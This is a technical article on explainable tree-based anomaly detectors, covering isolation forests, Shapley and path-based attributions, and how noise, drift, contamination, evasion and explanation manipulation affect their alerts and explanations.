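# Testing explainable tree-based anomaly detectors against noise and evasion

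## Tree-based anomaly detectors, their explanations and what can disturb them

Anomaly detection is the automated search for records that differ so much from the rest of a dataset that a different process may have produced them. Hospitals use it to find staff who open patient files without a reason, banks to find fraud, and network operators to find attacks. An explainable anomaly detector also lists the input features that contributed to each alert, usually with a number for each feature. Many of these detectors consist of decision trees, which train quickly and work well on ordinary tables of data. Noisy or manipulated inputs can make the alert or the explanation wrong, even when the other remains correct.

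*Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange* (Hoang, 2026) simulates access logs for eight hospitals and clinics that share patient records, and adds misuse to them. In one flagged session, a nurse opened a record at 02:15, 18 days after the patient's discharge, at a provider other than the patient's usual one. The alert came with a list for the analyst, in which the provider mismatch, the hour and the days since discharge had large positive numbers. Each number is an attribution, a measure of how much one feature contributed to one output of the detector. A reviewer can act on such a list, for instance by looking for a referral.

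The same detector also flagged a physician on call who opened a record at 20:00 at the patient's usual provider. This was a false alarm. Days since discharge and session length had positive attributions, while provider and hour had negative ones, meaning that they pulled the score towards normal. These attributions gave the reviewer some grounds to dismiss the alert, but they don't help with anomalies the detector misses. In the larger of Hoang's two datasets, the detector missed about 91% of the planted anomalies.

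Other systems present similar explanations in a different form. *NLLog* (2026), which rewrites machine logs as sentences before it looks for anomalies, gives security analysts a ranked list of at most 15 sentences, each with a signed contribution and an arrow showing its direction. The contributions are added to a base value of −14.76, and a total above zero means an anomaly.

These lists can inform audits and fault diagnosis. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026), five audit and compliance professionals reviewed explanations for 20 flagged bank transactions and remarked that the attributions gave them the wording they needed to justify an audit finding. They rated how good the explanations seemed, not whether they were correct. Brito, Susto and colleagues (2021), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approach for Unsupervised Fault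 Detection and Diagnosis*, designed a method for diagnosing rotating machinery without labelled examples of past faults. A detector flags unusual vibration and the ranking of the attributions then indicates the type of fault, so a wrong list can lead an engineer to repair the wrong part.

### Trees, forests and labels

A decision tree is a branching series of tests on single features. For example, a tree might test whether the provider is the patient's usual one and, if not, whether the hour is before 06:00. Every record follows one path from the first test, the root, to an end point, a leaf, which holds the output. Training usually means choosing, at each node, the feature and threshold that best separate records with different labels.

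A single tree tends to overfit its training data, so most practical models are tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees. A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the records, considers only a random selection of features at each split, and averages the trees' outputs. Boosting trains trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. XGBoost is the best-known software for boosting trees.

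Random forests and boosted trees are normally supervised, meaning they learn from records labelled as normal or anomalous. With good labels they do very well. In *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP*, Wu, Koshovyi and colleagues (2026) cite a random forest with 99.92% accuracy on a public dataset of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic to overwhelm it. They still chose an unsupervised method for the network detector they built with Ericsson, because accurate labels for real traffic are slow and difficult to obtain. Szalai and Horváth (2026) point out in *RIFT* that a supervised detector also tends to learn the known kinds of anomaly instead of the limits of normal behaviour, and so to miss new kinds.

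Sometimes there are too few cases to learn from. Drew, Brautbar and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning*, describe a detector that the security company CrowdStrike runs to catch people who misuse its product. They gathered labels from old alerts, threat-hunting tickets, staged attacks and manual investigations, but confirmed cases of abuse were still so rare that they preferred unsupervised methods.

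Without labels, a developer can train a detector on normal data only or on all the accumulated data, anomalies included. An earlier Ericsson detector took the first approach, training during a warm-up period of harmless traffic. Someone must then vouch that the data are clean. For the second approach, *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026) models the sample as a mixture in which most records come from the normal distribution and an unknown share, below one half, comes from an arbitrary other distribution. The isolation forest works in either setting, but people usually choose it for the second.

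### The isolation forest

Most detectors before 2008 built a profile of normal data and flagged records that did not fit it. *Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) proposed isolating the anomalies directly. The method relies on anomalies being few and different, so that random splits of the data soon separate them from the other records. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) calls it "arguably the most popular anomaly detector".

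To build one tree, the algorithm takes a random subsample of n records, typically 256. It picks a feature at random, then a threshold at random between that feature's smallest and largest values among the current records, without evaluating how good the split is. Records below the threshold go left and the others go right. The algorithm repeats this in each part until every record is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit of log₂ n, which is 8 for 256 records. A typical forest has 100 such trees.

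Four payments of 1, 2, 3 and 10 show why random cuts find outliers. The first cut is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 10, so with probability 7/9 it lands between 3 and 10 and isolates the largest payment. For a single feature and trees without a depth limit, an exact formula that Szalai and Horváth restate gives an expected 1.24 cuts to isolate the payment of 10 and 2.88 to isolate the payment of 2. No such formula is known for more features, because the expected number depends on the whole arrangement of the points, and the forest estimates it by averaging over its trees.

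The anomaly score of a record x turns that average into a number between 0 and 1:

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n))

Here h(x) is the path length of x in one tree, that is, the number of steps from the root to its leaf, and E[h(x)] is the mean over all trees. The divisor c(n) is the average length of an unsuccessful search in a binary search tree of n entries, and it stands in for the path of an unremarkable record:

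c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n, where H(k) ≈ ln k + 0.5772

For n = 256, H(255) is about 6.118, so c is about 2 × 6.118 − 1.992, or 10.24. A record with a mean path of 4 scores 2^(−4/10.24), about 0.76, and one with a mean path of 10.24 scores 2^(−1), exactly 0.5. A path can exceed the depth limit of 8 because, when a tree stops early and leaves m records in one leaf, the algorithm adds c(m) to the path as an estimate of the missing cuts. For example, a leaf at depth 8 with four records counts as a path of about ten.

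An anomaly score only ranks records, so someone has to choose the threshold for alerts. Common software asks the user for a "contamination ratio", the share of records to flag. The name can mislead, because the setting is only a guess at how much contamination the data contain. At CrowdStrike, Drew and colleagues found that flagging the top 20% of events caught all the known malicious ones, and flagging 2.5% or less still caught 40% of them. Flagging more events also raises the false-positive rate, the share of normal inputs that the detector flags, and comparing two detectors only makes sense at the same false-positive rate. Even a well-chosen threshold selects records that are rare but not necessarily malicious. For example, an unusual but harmless company VPN can raise the score. CrowdStrike therefore uses its forest as a filter and combines the score with risk ratings from human experts.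 The combined system covered 35% more known abuse than the earlier hand-written rules, with 30% fewer alerts.

### Why a forest needs a computed explanation

A single decision tree can serve as its own explanation, because the path of a flagged record can be read as a sentence, such as "the provider differs from the usual one, and the hour is before 06:00". In an ensemble of 100 trees, a record may go through up to eight tests per tree, or 800 in total. The thresholds of these tests overlap, and the tests have no order of importance.

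Isolation forests are harder to explain than random forests. A test sits near the root of a tree in a random forest because it separated the labels well, but in an isolation forest it sits there by chance. *Interpretable Anomaly Detection with DIFFI* (Carletti, Terzi and Susto, 2020) identifies this as the obstacle to interpretation. The anomaly score does not help either. *Signatures to help interpretability of anomalies* (2025) notes that a high score shows only that a record lies in a sparsely populated region, not which feature put it there.

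Diop tried to explain each flagged record by counting the features on its path through every tree, giving more weight to nodes near the root. On synthetic data with known causes, Diop measured how often a feature that was responsible for the anomaly ranked above one that was not. The counts scored 0.498 when a single feature caused the anomaly and 0.499 when a combination did, while a random ranking scores 0.5. Scores near 0.5 are to be expected, because the algorithm picks the feature at every node at random, without looking at the data. A usable explanation has to take into account what effect the splits had.

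### Shapley values

The most common way to attribute a detector's output to individual features is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players and the detector's output is the payoff. Suppose a record's features all start hidden and are revealed one at a time. Each reveal can raise or lower the expected output. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders of revealing the features.

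Write v(S) for the expected output when only the features in the set S are known, and p for the number of features. The attribution of feature j is then

φ(j) = Σ ( |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ) × ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain j. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

Suppose a detector uses two features, the hour and a provider mismatch. Its expected score is 0.45 when neither is known, 0.50 when only the hour is known, 0.60 when only the mismatch is known, and 0.75 when both are known. The hour adds 0.05 if it is revealed first and 0.15 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.10. The mismatch adds 0.15 if first and 0.25 if second, so its value is 0.20. The two values sum to 0.30, the difference between 0.45 and 0.75. Shapley values always sum to this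 difference, so an analyst's screen can show a base value and a column of contributions that add up to the score.

The formula has a practical difficulty and a conceptual one. The practical difficulty is that it uses every subset of the features, and the Ericsson detector's 80 features have about 10²⁴ subsets. SHAP, the software that made Shapley explanations popular, can estimate the values for any model, but it has to query the model hundreds or thousands of times per record. The TreeSHAP algorithm computes the values quickly for trees.

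Hiding a feature is conceptually difficult because a detector cannot run on an incomplete record. The explainer has to fill in the hidden features, often from background data, a set of reference inputs against which it compares the record. TreeSHAP's path-dependent and interventional variants do this differently. An attribution therefore always depends on which alternative values are used for the hidden features.

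### Attributions read from the paths

The alternative is to use the structure of the isolation forest itself. Local-DIFFI, the method of Carletti and colleagues for single records, starts from the observation that a short path is the forest's only evidence of an anomaly. For a tree in which the record's path has length h, every feature tested on that path receives the weight

1/h − 1/h_max

each time it occurs, where h_max is the depth limit. With a limit of 8, a path of length 2 earns 0.375 per test, a path of length 4 earns 0.125, and a path that runs to the limit earns nothing, because that tree failed to isolate the record. The method adds up the weights over all trees and divides each feature's total by the number of times the feature occurred. The division removes the luck of the draw.

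Within one tree, then, all features on the path get equal credit for each test. Their scores differ only once credit is averaged across trees. Suppose the nurse's session follows a path of length 2 in one tree, through provider mismatch and hour, and a path of length 4 in another, through session length, role, hour and session length again. The average credit per test is 0.375 for the mismatch, 0.25 for the hour, and 0.125 each for session length and role. With 100 trees, features that keep appearing on short paths rank highest.

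Carletti and colleagues compared Local-DIFFI with SHAP in two tests. The first used synthetic records with two meaningful features and four of pure noise, plus 300 extra anomalies whose cause was known by construction. Both methods ranked the right feature or features first for every anomaly that the forest detected. Local-DIFFI took 0.023 seconds per record and SHAP 0.221.

The second test used the chemical composition of glass samples, with window glass as normal and headlamp glass as the anomaly. Headlamps contain barium for heat resistance and aluminium for reflection. Local-DIFFI mostly ranked those two elements highest, while SHAP ranked barium first and magnesium second. Carletti and colleagues count this in favour of their method, but the inference is weaker than it looks because it relies on which elements ought to matter in headlamps, and the forest may well have isolated these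 samples by their magnesium. If it did, SHAP explained the detector better.

*Enhancing interpretability and generalizability in extended isolation forests* (Arcudi, Frizzo and colleagues, 2024) presents ExIFFI, which measures how strongly each split isolates the explained record instead of using path length. At each node, it divides the number of training records in the node by the number in the child that the explained record enters. If a node holds 100 records and the explained record enters a child with 10, the weight is 100/10 = 10. If it enters the child with the other 90, the weight is about 1.1. The method sums these weights along the path and over the trees, and corrects for how often each feature was used.

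ExIFFI also covers the extended isolation forest, which cuts the data along slanted planes. Ordinary isolation forests cut along one feature at a time, and *Function Based Isolation Forest (FuBIF)* (2025) notes that this can bias the scores when the signal lies in a combination of features. A slanted cut involves several features, so ExIFFI splits the weight according to the plane's direction. If the direction has components 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2, a weight of 10 becomes 5, 7 and 2. ExIFFI did best on eight of 11 real datasets, measured by how well the detector still performs with features selected using each ranking. The paper reporting this result also introduced the measure, so the result needs some caution.

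Path-based attributions take little compute and need no background data. But they are reasonable heuristics, with no defining property like the one that makes Shapley values add up to the score. Two explainers can therefore give different lists of features for the same alert even when both work correctly.

### Five disturbances

What can go wrong depends on who interferes and where. The table sets out the cases.

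| Disturbance | Who or what causes it | What it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Faulty sensors, rounding, missing or mistyped values; nobody intends it | The input |
| Drift | Change in the monitored system, such as new software or new working hours | The inputs that arrive after training |
| Contamination | Accident, when anomalies sit unnoticed among the records, or an attacker who plants some | The training data |
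| Evasion | An attacker who wants no alert | The input, after training |
| Manipulation of the explanation | An attacker who wants to mislead the analyst, or an owner who wants to pass an audit | The input, the model, or the explainer and its background data |

Noise and evasion can produce the same small change to an input, but they call for different tests because noise is random, whereas an attacker chooses the change. If one small change in a thousand hides a certain anomaly, noise will seldom produce it, but an attacker who can try several thousand variants will probably find it. This is a black-box attack, which relies on the scores or labels the detector returns and requires no knowledge of the trees. To make such tests comparable, the tester fixes a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed, written ε when it limits each feature separately.

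The usual remedy for drift, retraining on recent data, can cause contamination. Networks are reconfigured often and attackers change their methods, so a fixed model goes out of date, as Wu and colleagues stress. But recent data arrive unlabelled, so the new model is also trained on any anomalies they contain.

A little contamination can make an outlier look much more ordinary. If a fifth payment of 10.5 is added to the earlier payments of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the expected number of cuts for the 10 rises from 1.24 to 2.24, because the forest must now also separate it from its neighbour. The figure for the 2 hardly changes, from 2.88 to 2.93, so the difference between the outlier and an ordinary payment shrinks by more than half. Small subsamples reduce this effect because two rare records seldom land in the same one. Because of this problem, Arcudi and colleagues evaluate every detector twice,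 once after training on all the data and once after training on normal records only.

Manipulation of the explanation is the least familiar of the five. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys more than 50 papers on the subject. In its notation, f is the model, g is the explainer, and an attacker changes x into x′. In an evasion attack, f(x) and f(x′) differ. In an attack on the explanation, f(x) and f(x′) are nearly equal but g(f, x) and g(f, x′) differ, so the alert remains but the explanation leads the analyst to look in the wrong place. The attacker can also leave the input unchanged and instead alter the data the explainer relies on or tamper with the model. The survey also includes the reverse case, in which a hidden trigger changes the output but not the explanation.

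The first attacks on explanations, in work on neural networks from 2019 and earlier, followed the gradient, the direction in which a tiny change in the input alters the explanation fastest. Trees have no such direction because their output is flat between thresholds and jumps at them. Attacks on trees are still possible, but they are less convenient because the attacker has to search by other means.

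### Robustness, stability and fidelity

A detector is robust if its decision to raise an alert or not stays correct under every allowed change to the tested inputs. Trying a thousand random changes and finding them all harmless does not prove robustness, because an untried change could still be harmful. Resilience is stricter because it also requires correct decisions under every allowed change to other inputs that could have been drawn near the tested ones.

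Stability and fidelity are properties of the explanation. An explanation is stable if small changes in the input change it only a little. It has fidelity if the features it names are the ones that move the detector's output. Testers often measure fidelity by deletion and insertion. In deletion, they replace the named features with typical values, starting with the most important, and the anomaly score should fall quickly. In insertion, they start with a record of typical values and restore the real ones in the same order, and the score should rise quickly.

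Diop ran this test on 33 real datasets, using medians as the typical values, and subtracted the deletion result from the insertion result to get a score between −1 and 1. The depth-weighted votes that had failed on synthetic data scored 0.031, only marginally above a random ranking. The test itself is imperfect because a record that mixes real values with medians may be a combination that never occurs, and a detector of unusual combinations can react to that.

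An explanation can be perfectly stable and still worthless. Suppose a bank shows the same feature ranking with every alert, based on averages over all flagged transactions. As in the banking study above, amount comes first, followed by frequency, location and hour. No change to a transaction can alter this ranking. If a payment of an ordinary amount triggers an alert purely because of its hour, the ranking still puts amount first, even though replacing the amount with the median would not change the score.

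In the opposite case, the explanation changes while the output stays the same, and a detector with two rules is enough to show this. It outputs 1, an alert, if a payment occurs before 05:00 or exceeds 1,000 euros, and 0 otherwise. The background data consist of one normal payment of 100 euros at noon. A payment of 995 euros at 04:55 triggers an alert, with Shapley values of 1 for the hour and 0 for the amount. If the amount rises to 1,005 euros, either feature alone would trigger the alert, so each gets ½. If the payment is then delayed by ten minutes, to 05:05, the values are 0 for the hour and 1 for the amount. Changes of ten euros and ten minutes have moved the whole attribution from the hour to the amount.

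Each of the three explanations is correct for its own input. The reason for the detector's output differed each time, because the detector consists of thresholds and the payment crossed two of them. A change in attribution therefore does not prove that the explainer is bad, and an explainer that smoothed out the jump would be more stable but less faithful to the detector.

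## Two trees with identical outputs and different explanations

In the payment example, the attributions changed because the payment changed, but attributions can also differ when the input and output stay the same. Two decision trees can return the same output for every input, and one variant of TreeSHAP can still rank a different feature highest in each. This can happen without noise or an attacker, so it limits how far anyone can trust a tree explanation even on clean data. The difference comes from how the algorithm treats hidden features.

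### The path-dependent variant

Before TreeSHAP, the usual way to explain a tree's output was to follow the record's path through the tree and note how the average output changed at each test. This is the Saabas method, named after its developer and implemented in the software package TreeInterpreter. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed its flaw in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. Their first tree predicts a disease risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. A quarter of the training records fall into each of the four combinations of symptoms, so the average risk is 20. If the tree tests for fever first, the average rises from 20 to 40 at that test and from 40 to 80 at the test for cough. The method therefore credits fever with 20 points and cough with 40, although both symptoms affect the prediction equally. When the researchers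 asked 34 people to divide the 60 points, most preferred an equal split.

In the second tree, cough also adds 10 points on its own, and the tree tests for it first. The credit for cough falls from 40 to 25, although cough matters more. Shapley values avoid this. They give 30 points to each symptom in the first tree, and 35 to cough and 30 to fever in the second.

Computing them requires the expected output when only some features are known. Path-dependent TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in the same paper, takes it from the record counts that a tree stores during training:

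1. Start at the root. If the test there uses a known feature, follow the branch that the explained record takes.
2. If the test uses a hidden feature, follow both branches, and weight each by the share of the training records at that node that went down it.
3. At the leaves, multiply each leaf's value by the accumulated weight and add up the results.

Repeating this for every set of known features would take too long. TreeSHAP gets the same values by sending all the sets down the tree in one pass and tracking what share of the sets of each size reaches each branch. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. Lundberg and colleagues explained an output of a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

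An ensemble's attributions are the sums of its trees' attributions. The trees in an isolation forest produce path lengths, so TreeSHAP divides the average path length among the features, not the anomaly score.

### The interventional variant

Interventional TreeSHAP uses background data instead of the training counts. It takes the known features from the explained record and the hidden ones from each background record, runs the detector on each combination, and averages the outputs.

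There is a shortcut here too, which *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) sets out. The algorithm sends the explained record and one background record down the tree together. As long as both take the same branch, the feature being tested makes no difference. Where they part, the algorithm explores both branches. On one it notes that the feature's value comes from the explained record, and on the other that it comes from the background record. If the same feature turns up again further down, the algorithm sticks to the earlier choice. Suppose it reaches a leaf with a features taken from the explained record and b from the background record. Each of the a features then gains the leaf's value times

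(a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!

and each of the b features loses the leaf's value times

a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!

The algorithm repeats this for every background record and averages the results, so its running time grows with the size of the background data.

### One output, two explanations

Suppose a detector outputs 1 if two flags are both on and 0 otherwise. Both flags are on in 40% of records, both are off in another 40%, and each is on alone in 10%. The record being explained has both flags on.

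One tree computes this output by testing flag 1 first and, if it is on, flag 2. Another tests the flags in the opposite order. Both trees give the same output for every input. The table shows the expected output for each set of known flags, followed by the attributions.

| | Path-dependent, flag 1 first | Path-dependent, flag 2 first | Interventional, either tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither flag known | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
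| Only flag 1 known | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only flag 2 known | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution of flag 1** | **0.45** | **0.15** | **0.30** |
| **Attribution of flag 2** | **0.15** | **0.45** | **0.30** |

In the tree that tests flag 1 first, the algorithm follows the "on" branch to the test of flag 2 if only flag 1 is known. Of the training records that reached this test, 80% have flag 2 on, so the expected output is 0.8. If only flag 2 is known, the algorithm averages over the two branches at the root, where half the records go each way. One branch ends in a leaf with output 0 and the other leads to an output of 1, so the expected output is 0.5. The attribution of flag 1 is therefore the average of 0.8 − 0.4 and 1 − 0.5, or 0.45, and that of flag 2 is the average of 0.5 − 0.4 and 1 − 0.8, or 0.15.

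The two flags are symmetrical, so the difference must come from the order of the tests. The figure of 0.8 reflects the flags' tendency to agree, because the second node's counts include only records with flag 1 on. The figure of 0.5 does not, because the root's counts cover all records, even though flag 1 is 80% likely to be on when flag 2 is on. Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, call this the path dependency issue: at each split on a hidden feature, the algorithm treats that feature as independent of the known ones.

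The interventional variant can be calculated with ten background records in the right proportions. The four with both flags on are identical to the explained record and contribute nothing. Against each of the four with both flags off, the output changes only once both flags have been switched on, so each flag gets ½. Against the record with only flag 1 on, flag 2 accounts for the whole difference and gets 1. Against the record with only flag 2 on, flag 1 gets 1. Averaged over the ten records, each flag gets (4 × ½ + 1)/10, or 0.30, regardless of the order in which the tree tests the flags.

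If the flags were independent, with a quarter of the records in each combination, both variants would give each flag 0.375 in both trees. The fever and cough records were split this way, so that example does not reveal the problem.

In a large ensemble the effect can partly cancel out. If half the trees test flag 1 first and half test flag 2 first, the path-dependent attributions average 0.30 for each flag. An isolation forest picks its features at random, so it should come closer to this balance than boosted trees, whose training searches for the best split and may repeatedly put the same feature first.

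### How often the choice matters

In *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) constructed an example to answer a possible objection, that training picks the better of two trees and so the other is irrelevant. They work for Discover Financial Services, an American lender, and US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision.

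Filom and colleagues give an example with two features, each between −1 and 1. The output is 2.03 whenever feature 2 is negative. When feature 2 is positive, the output is 1 if feature 1 is negative and 2 if feature 1 is positive. One tree tests feature 2 at the root and the other tests feature 1. With the proportions of records they chose, the two root splits separate the outputs almost equally well, so a small change in the training data could change which tree a developer gets.

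The attributions below are for the 27% of records with an output of 1. They are negative because 1 is less than the average output of 1.74.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that tests feature 2 first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree that tests feature 1 first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

An applicant with these values would hear a different main reason depending on which tree the lender happened to train.

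*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) independently proves that two trees with identical outputs can get different path-dependent attributions, and that these attributions need not approach the interventional values even with unlimited data. In the paper's simulations with boosted trees and two features whose correlation was only 0.3, the error of the path-dependent variant did not shrink as the data grew.

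They then trained an XGBoost model on each of 96 public datasets. For each model, they estimated the main effects and interactions that make up Shapley values, once from path counts and once from the full training data. In 33 of the datasets, the importance of at least one leading component differed by more than 30% between the two estimates. In a dataset on incomes, the estimate from the full data showed a slight positive effect for husbands of working age and an effect near or below zero for wives. The path counts gave zero for both, which would suggest that age affects the two groups alike.

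Filling in features from too small a background sample also causes errors. Liu and colleagues found differences above 30% in 18 datasets when they used 50 background records, and in nine datasets when they used 100. They suggest checking whether the results change when the sample doubles, for example from 100 records to 200.

### Attributions move in steps

Filom and colleagues also prove that a tree's thresholds determine where its attributions can change. Extending every threshold across the whole input space divides the space into a grid of boxes. Under both variants of TreeSHAP, the attributions are constant within each box and can jump only where the input crosses a threshold. For an ensemble, the grid combines the thresholds of all its trees.

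The output is constant between thresholds too, but the grid is finer than the division into leaves, so attributions can change within a leaf. In the two-feature example, the tree that tests feature 2 first sends every record with a negative feature 2 to a single leaf with output 2.03. If feature 1 of such a record rises from slightly below zero to slightly above it, the record stays in that leaf, but the attribution of feature 1 rises from −0.195 to +0.135 and that of feature 2 falls from 0.485 to 0.155. Both variants give these numbers for this tree.

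As in the payment example, the jump does not mean that the explainer is wrong. The output is 2.03 on both sides of the jump, but a positive feature 2 would have lowered it to 1 when feature 1 is negative and only to 2 when feature 1 is positive. Feature 2 therefore matters much less when feature 1 is positive.

If a tester adds noise too small to cross any threshold, the attributions will be perfectly stable, however good or bad the explainer is. The tester should therefore base the size of the noise on the distance between thresholds or on the noise that occurs in practice. The number of thresholds also matters. An isolation forest of 100 trees with 256 records each can contain up to 25,500 thresholds, but crossing one usually affects a single tree, which contributes one hundredth of the average. A single decision tree's output changes in fewer, larger steps.

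### The case for each variant

A user may get one variant or the other without choosing it. XGBoost and LightGBM, another library for boosted trees, compute path-dependent values, while the SHAP package uses the interventional variant by default, so two analysts with the same model can get different lists.

The main argument for the interventional variant is that its explanations depend only on what the detector returns for each input, not on how a developer built the detector. That seems the right property for explaining why this detector raised this alert.

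The path-dependent variant is much faster and needs no background data, the choice of which can change the explanation. Liu and colleagues compared running times with 20 trees and 8,000 records, which served both as the records to explain and as background. The interventional variant in the SHAP package took 295 seconds, and the path-dependent variant took 0.09 seconds. Their own algorithm, FastPD, narrowed the gap by computing interventional values from the full background in 1.26 seconds.

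Path-dependent TreeSHAP accounts for correlations between features at some nodes and ignores them at others, as in the flags example. Another reason some people prefer it is that it seems to respect those correlations. Lundberg and colleagues meant it to estimate conditional expectations, which average the hidden features only over records that match the known ones, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) lists TreeSHAP among the conditional methods. But Filom and colleagues conclude that it estimates neither the conditional nor the interventional values, however large the dataset. An argument for conditional values is therefore only a weak argument for path-dependent TreeSHAP.

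Zhou and colleagues summarise the strengths and weaknesses of conditional values. These values can give importance to a feature the model never used because it correlates with one the model did use, which is odd in an explanation of the model. But interventional values can hide a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive feature. If a fraud detector uses postcodes, and postcodes largely reveal ethnicity, interventional values give importance to the postcode and none to ethnicity.

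The most serious objection to the interventional variant is that it runs the detector on combinations of features that never occur. Suppose the two flags always agree, with both on in half the records and both off in the rest. One detector outputs 1 if flag 1 is on, and another outputs 1 if both are on. They give the same output on every record that exists. But for a record with both flags on, the interventional attributions to flags 1 and 2 are 0.5 and 0 for the first detector, and 0.25 and 0.25 for the second. The difference comes entirely from combinations with one flag on and one off.

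Liu and colleagues reply that it depends on what the user wants to explain. The model's behavior outside the data may well interest someone who wants to understand the model itself, but it will mislead someone who wants to learn about the world through the model, because no data supports the model's outputs there.

The objection is stronger for anomaly detectors, because they are designed to react to unusual combinations. A mixture of two ordinary records can fall in a sparse region and get a high score, and the attribution then partly reflects the strangeness of the mixture. But an attacker would explore how the detector responds to such combinations. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024), which extends the algorithm to interactions between features, leaves the choice between the variants to the application. For explaining alerts, the interventional variant seems the better default. The path-dependent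 variant is a reasonable shortcut if the features are nearly independent or if the two variants agree on a sample of alerts.

### Attributions as intervals

Even when a single tree's structure and the explainer are fixed, the attributions depend on the training data, because each leaf's value is estimated from that data. In a classification tree, the value is the share of the leaf's training records in the class of interest, such as fraud. In a leaf with five records, one more record can change that share considerably.

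Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, turn this uncertainty into an interval for each attribution. They imagine that a few extra records without labels had landed in the leaves. If a leaf has N records, of which n belong to the class, and m unlabelled ones arrive, then its value lies somewhere in the interval

[ n / (N + m), (n + m) / (N + m) ]

The lower end is the value if none of the new records belongs to the class, and the upper end is the value if all of them do. The paper illustrates this with a tree of four leaves and six extra records.

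| Leaf | Records in the class / all records | Value | Records added | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 / 60 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.328 to 0.344 |
| 2 | 20 / 50 | 0.400 | 2 | 0.385 to 0.423 |
| 3 | 10 / 30 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.323 to 0.355 |
| 4 | 30 / 50 | 0.600 | 2 | 0.577 to 0.615 |

Every Shapley value is a weighted sum of the leaf values, which makes the step from leaves to attributions simple. The weights depend on the explained record, the tree's structure and the background data, but not on the leaf values. To find the lowest possible attribution, the method uses the lower end of the interval for each leaf with a positive weight and the upper end for each leaf with a negative weight. To find the highest, it swaps the two ends.

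The user chooses only the total number of extra records, and the method distributes them among the leaves. The pessimistic version searches for the distribution that changes the attribution most. It adds records one at a time, each to the leaf where that record has the largest effect. For a single tree, this gives the exact optimum because each further record in a leaf has less effect than the one before. The averaging version distributes the records at random and takes the expected result. In an example with the four leaves and six extra records, the pessimistic version lowers an attribution by 0.0575 and the averaging version by 0.0558.

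Zhu and colleagues tried the method on a decision tree that predicts diabetes, with two extra records. For one patient, whom the tree classed as not diabetic, the attributions had magnitudes of 0.137 for blood glucose and 0.130 for body mass index. Their pessimistic intervals, 0.133 to 0.141 and 0.122 to 0.135, overlap, so their order is uncertain. Age came third, with an interval of 0.053 to 0.073, well below both. An explanation that reflects this uncertainty would name glucose and body mass index as the two main factors without ranking them. For a second patient, glucose was clearly first, with an interval of 0.334 to 0.365, and the next feature was no higher than 0.114.

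Overlapping intervals do not prove that the two attributions can change order, because their extremes may require different leaf values. A sharper test computes an interval for the difference between the attributions. Zhu and colleagues describe this test but leave a detailed study to later work.

To test the intervals, they retrained each model 100 times on random resamples of its training data and recorded how much every attribution varied. They then checked whether the features with the widest intervals were also the ones that varied most. On four datasets, the rank correlation between interval width and variation was 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests, but only 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees. The intervals can thus show which attributions in a forest are the least certain, without any retraining. Rank correlation compares only order, however, so the intervals could still be far narrower than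 the real variation.

The intervals are probably too narrow in many cases, because the method keeps the structure of the trees fixed, while retraining can change the features and thresholds at every node. The method would not detect the problem with the two flags, where the leaf values are the same and only the order of the tests differs. For forests, it may also make the pessimistic intervals wider than necessary by placing extra records in combinations of leaves that no real record could reach.

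Intervals also tended to be wider where the forest's predictions had lower confidence, with correlations between width and confidence of −0.46 to −0.74. On synthetic data, using the cautious end of each interval instead of the ordinary Shapley value raised the probability of ranking an informative feature above an irrelevant one only from 0.82 to 0.83. An existing method that uses held-out records reached 0.85.

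### Path-based methods disagree too

Path-based attributions for isolation forests avoid the question of hidden features, but they raise the question of how to weight each test. Local-DIFFI gives the same credit to every test on a path. Kartha, Gautrais and Vercruyssen (2021), in *Why Are You Weird?*, propose to weight each test by how much it helped to isolate the record:

log₂( records in the node / records in the child that the explained record enters ) − 1

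A test that halves the records gets a weight of 0, because an ordinary split also halves them. A test that isolates one record out of 256 gets a weight of 7. If the record falls in the larger group, the weight is negative and can approach −1. This method can therefore count a feature as evidence that the record is normal, unlike ExIFFI, which uses the same ratio without the logarithm.

Suppose a tree first splits 256 records into two halves of 128 with a test on feature 2, then isolates the explained record from the rest of its half with a test on feature 1. Local-DIFFI gives both tests 1/2 − 1/8, or 0.375. The method of Kartha and colleagues gives 0 to feature 2 and 6 to feature 1, the feature that isolated the record.

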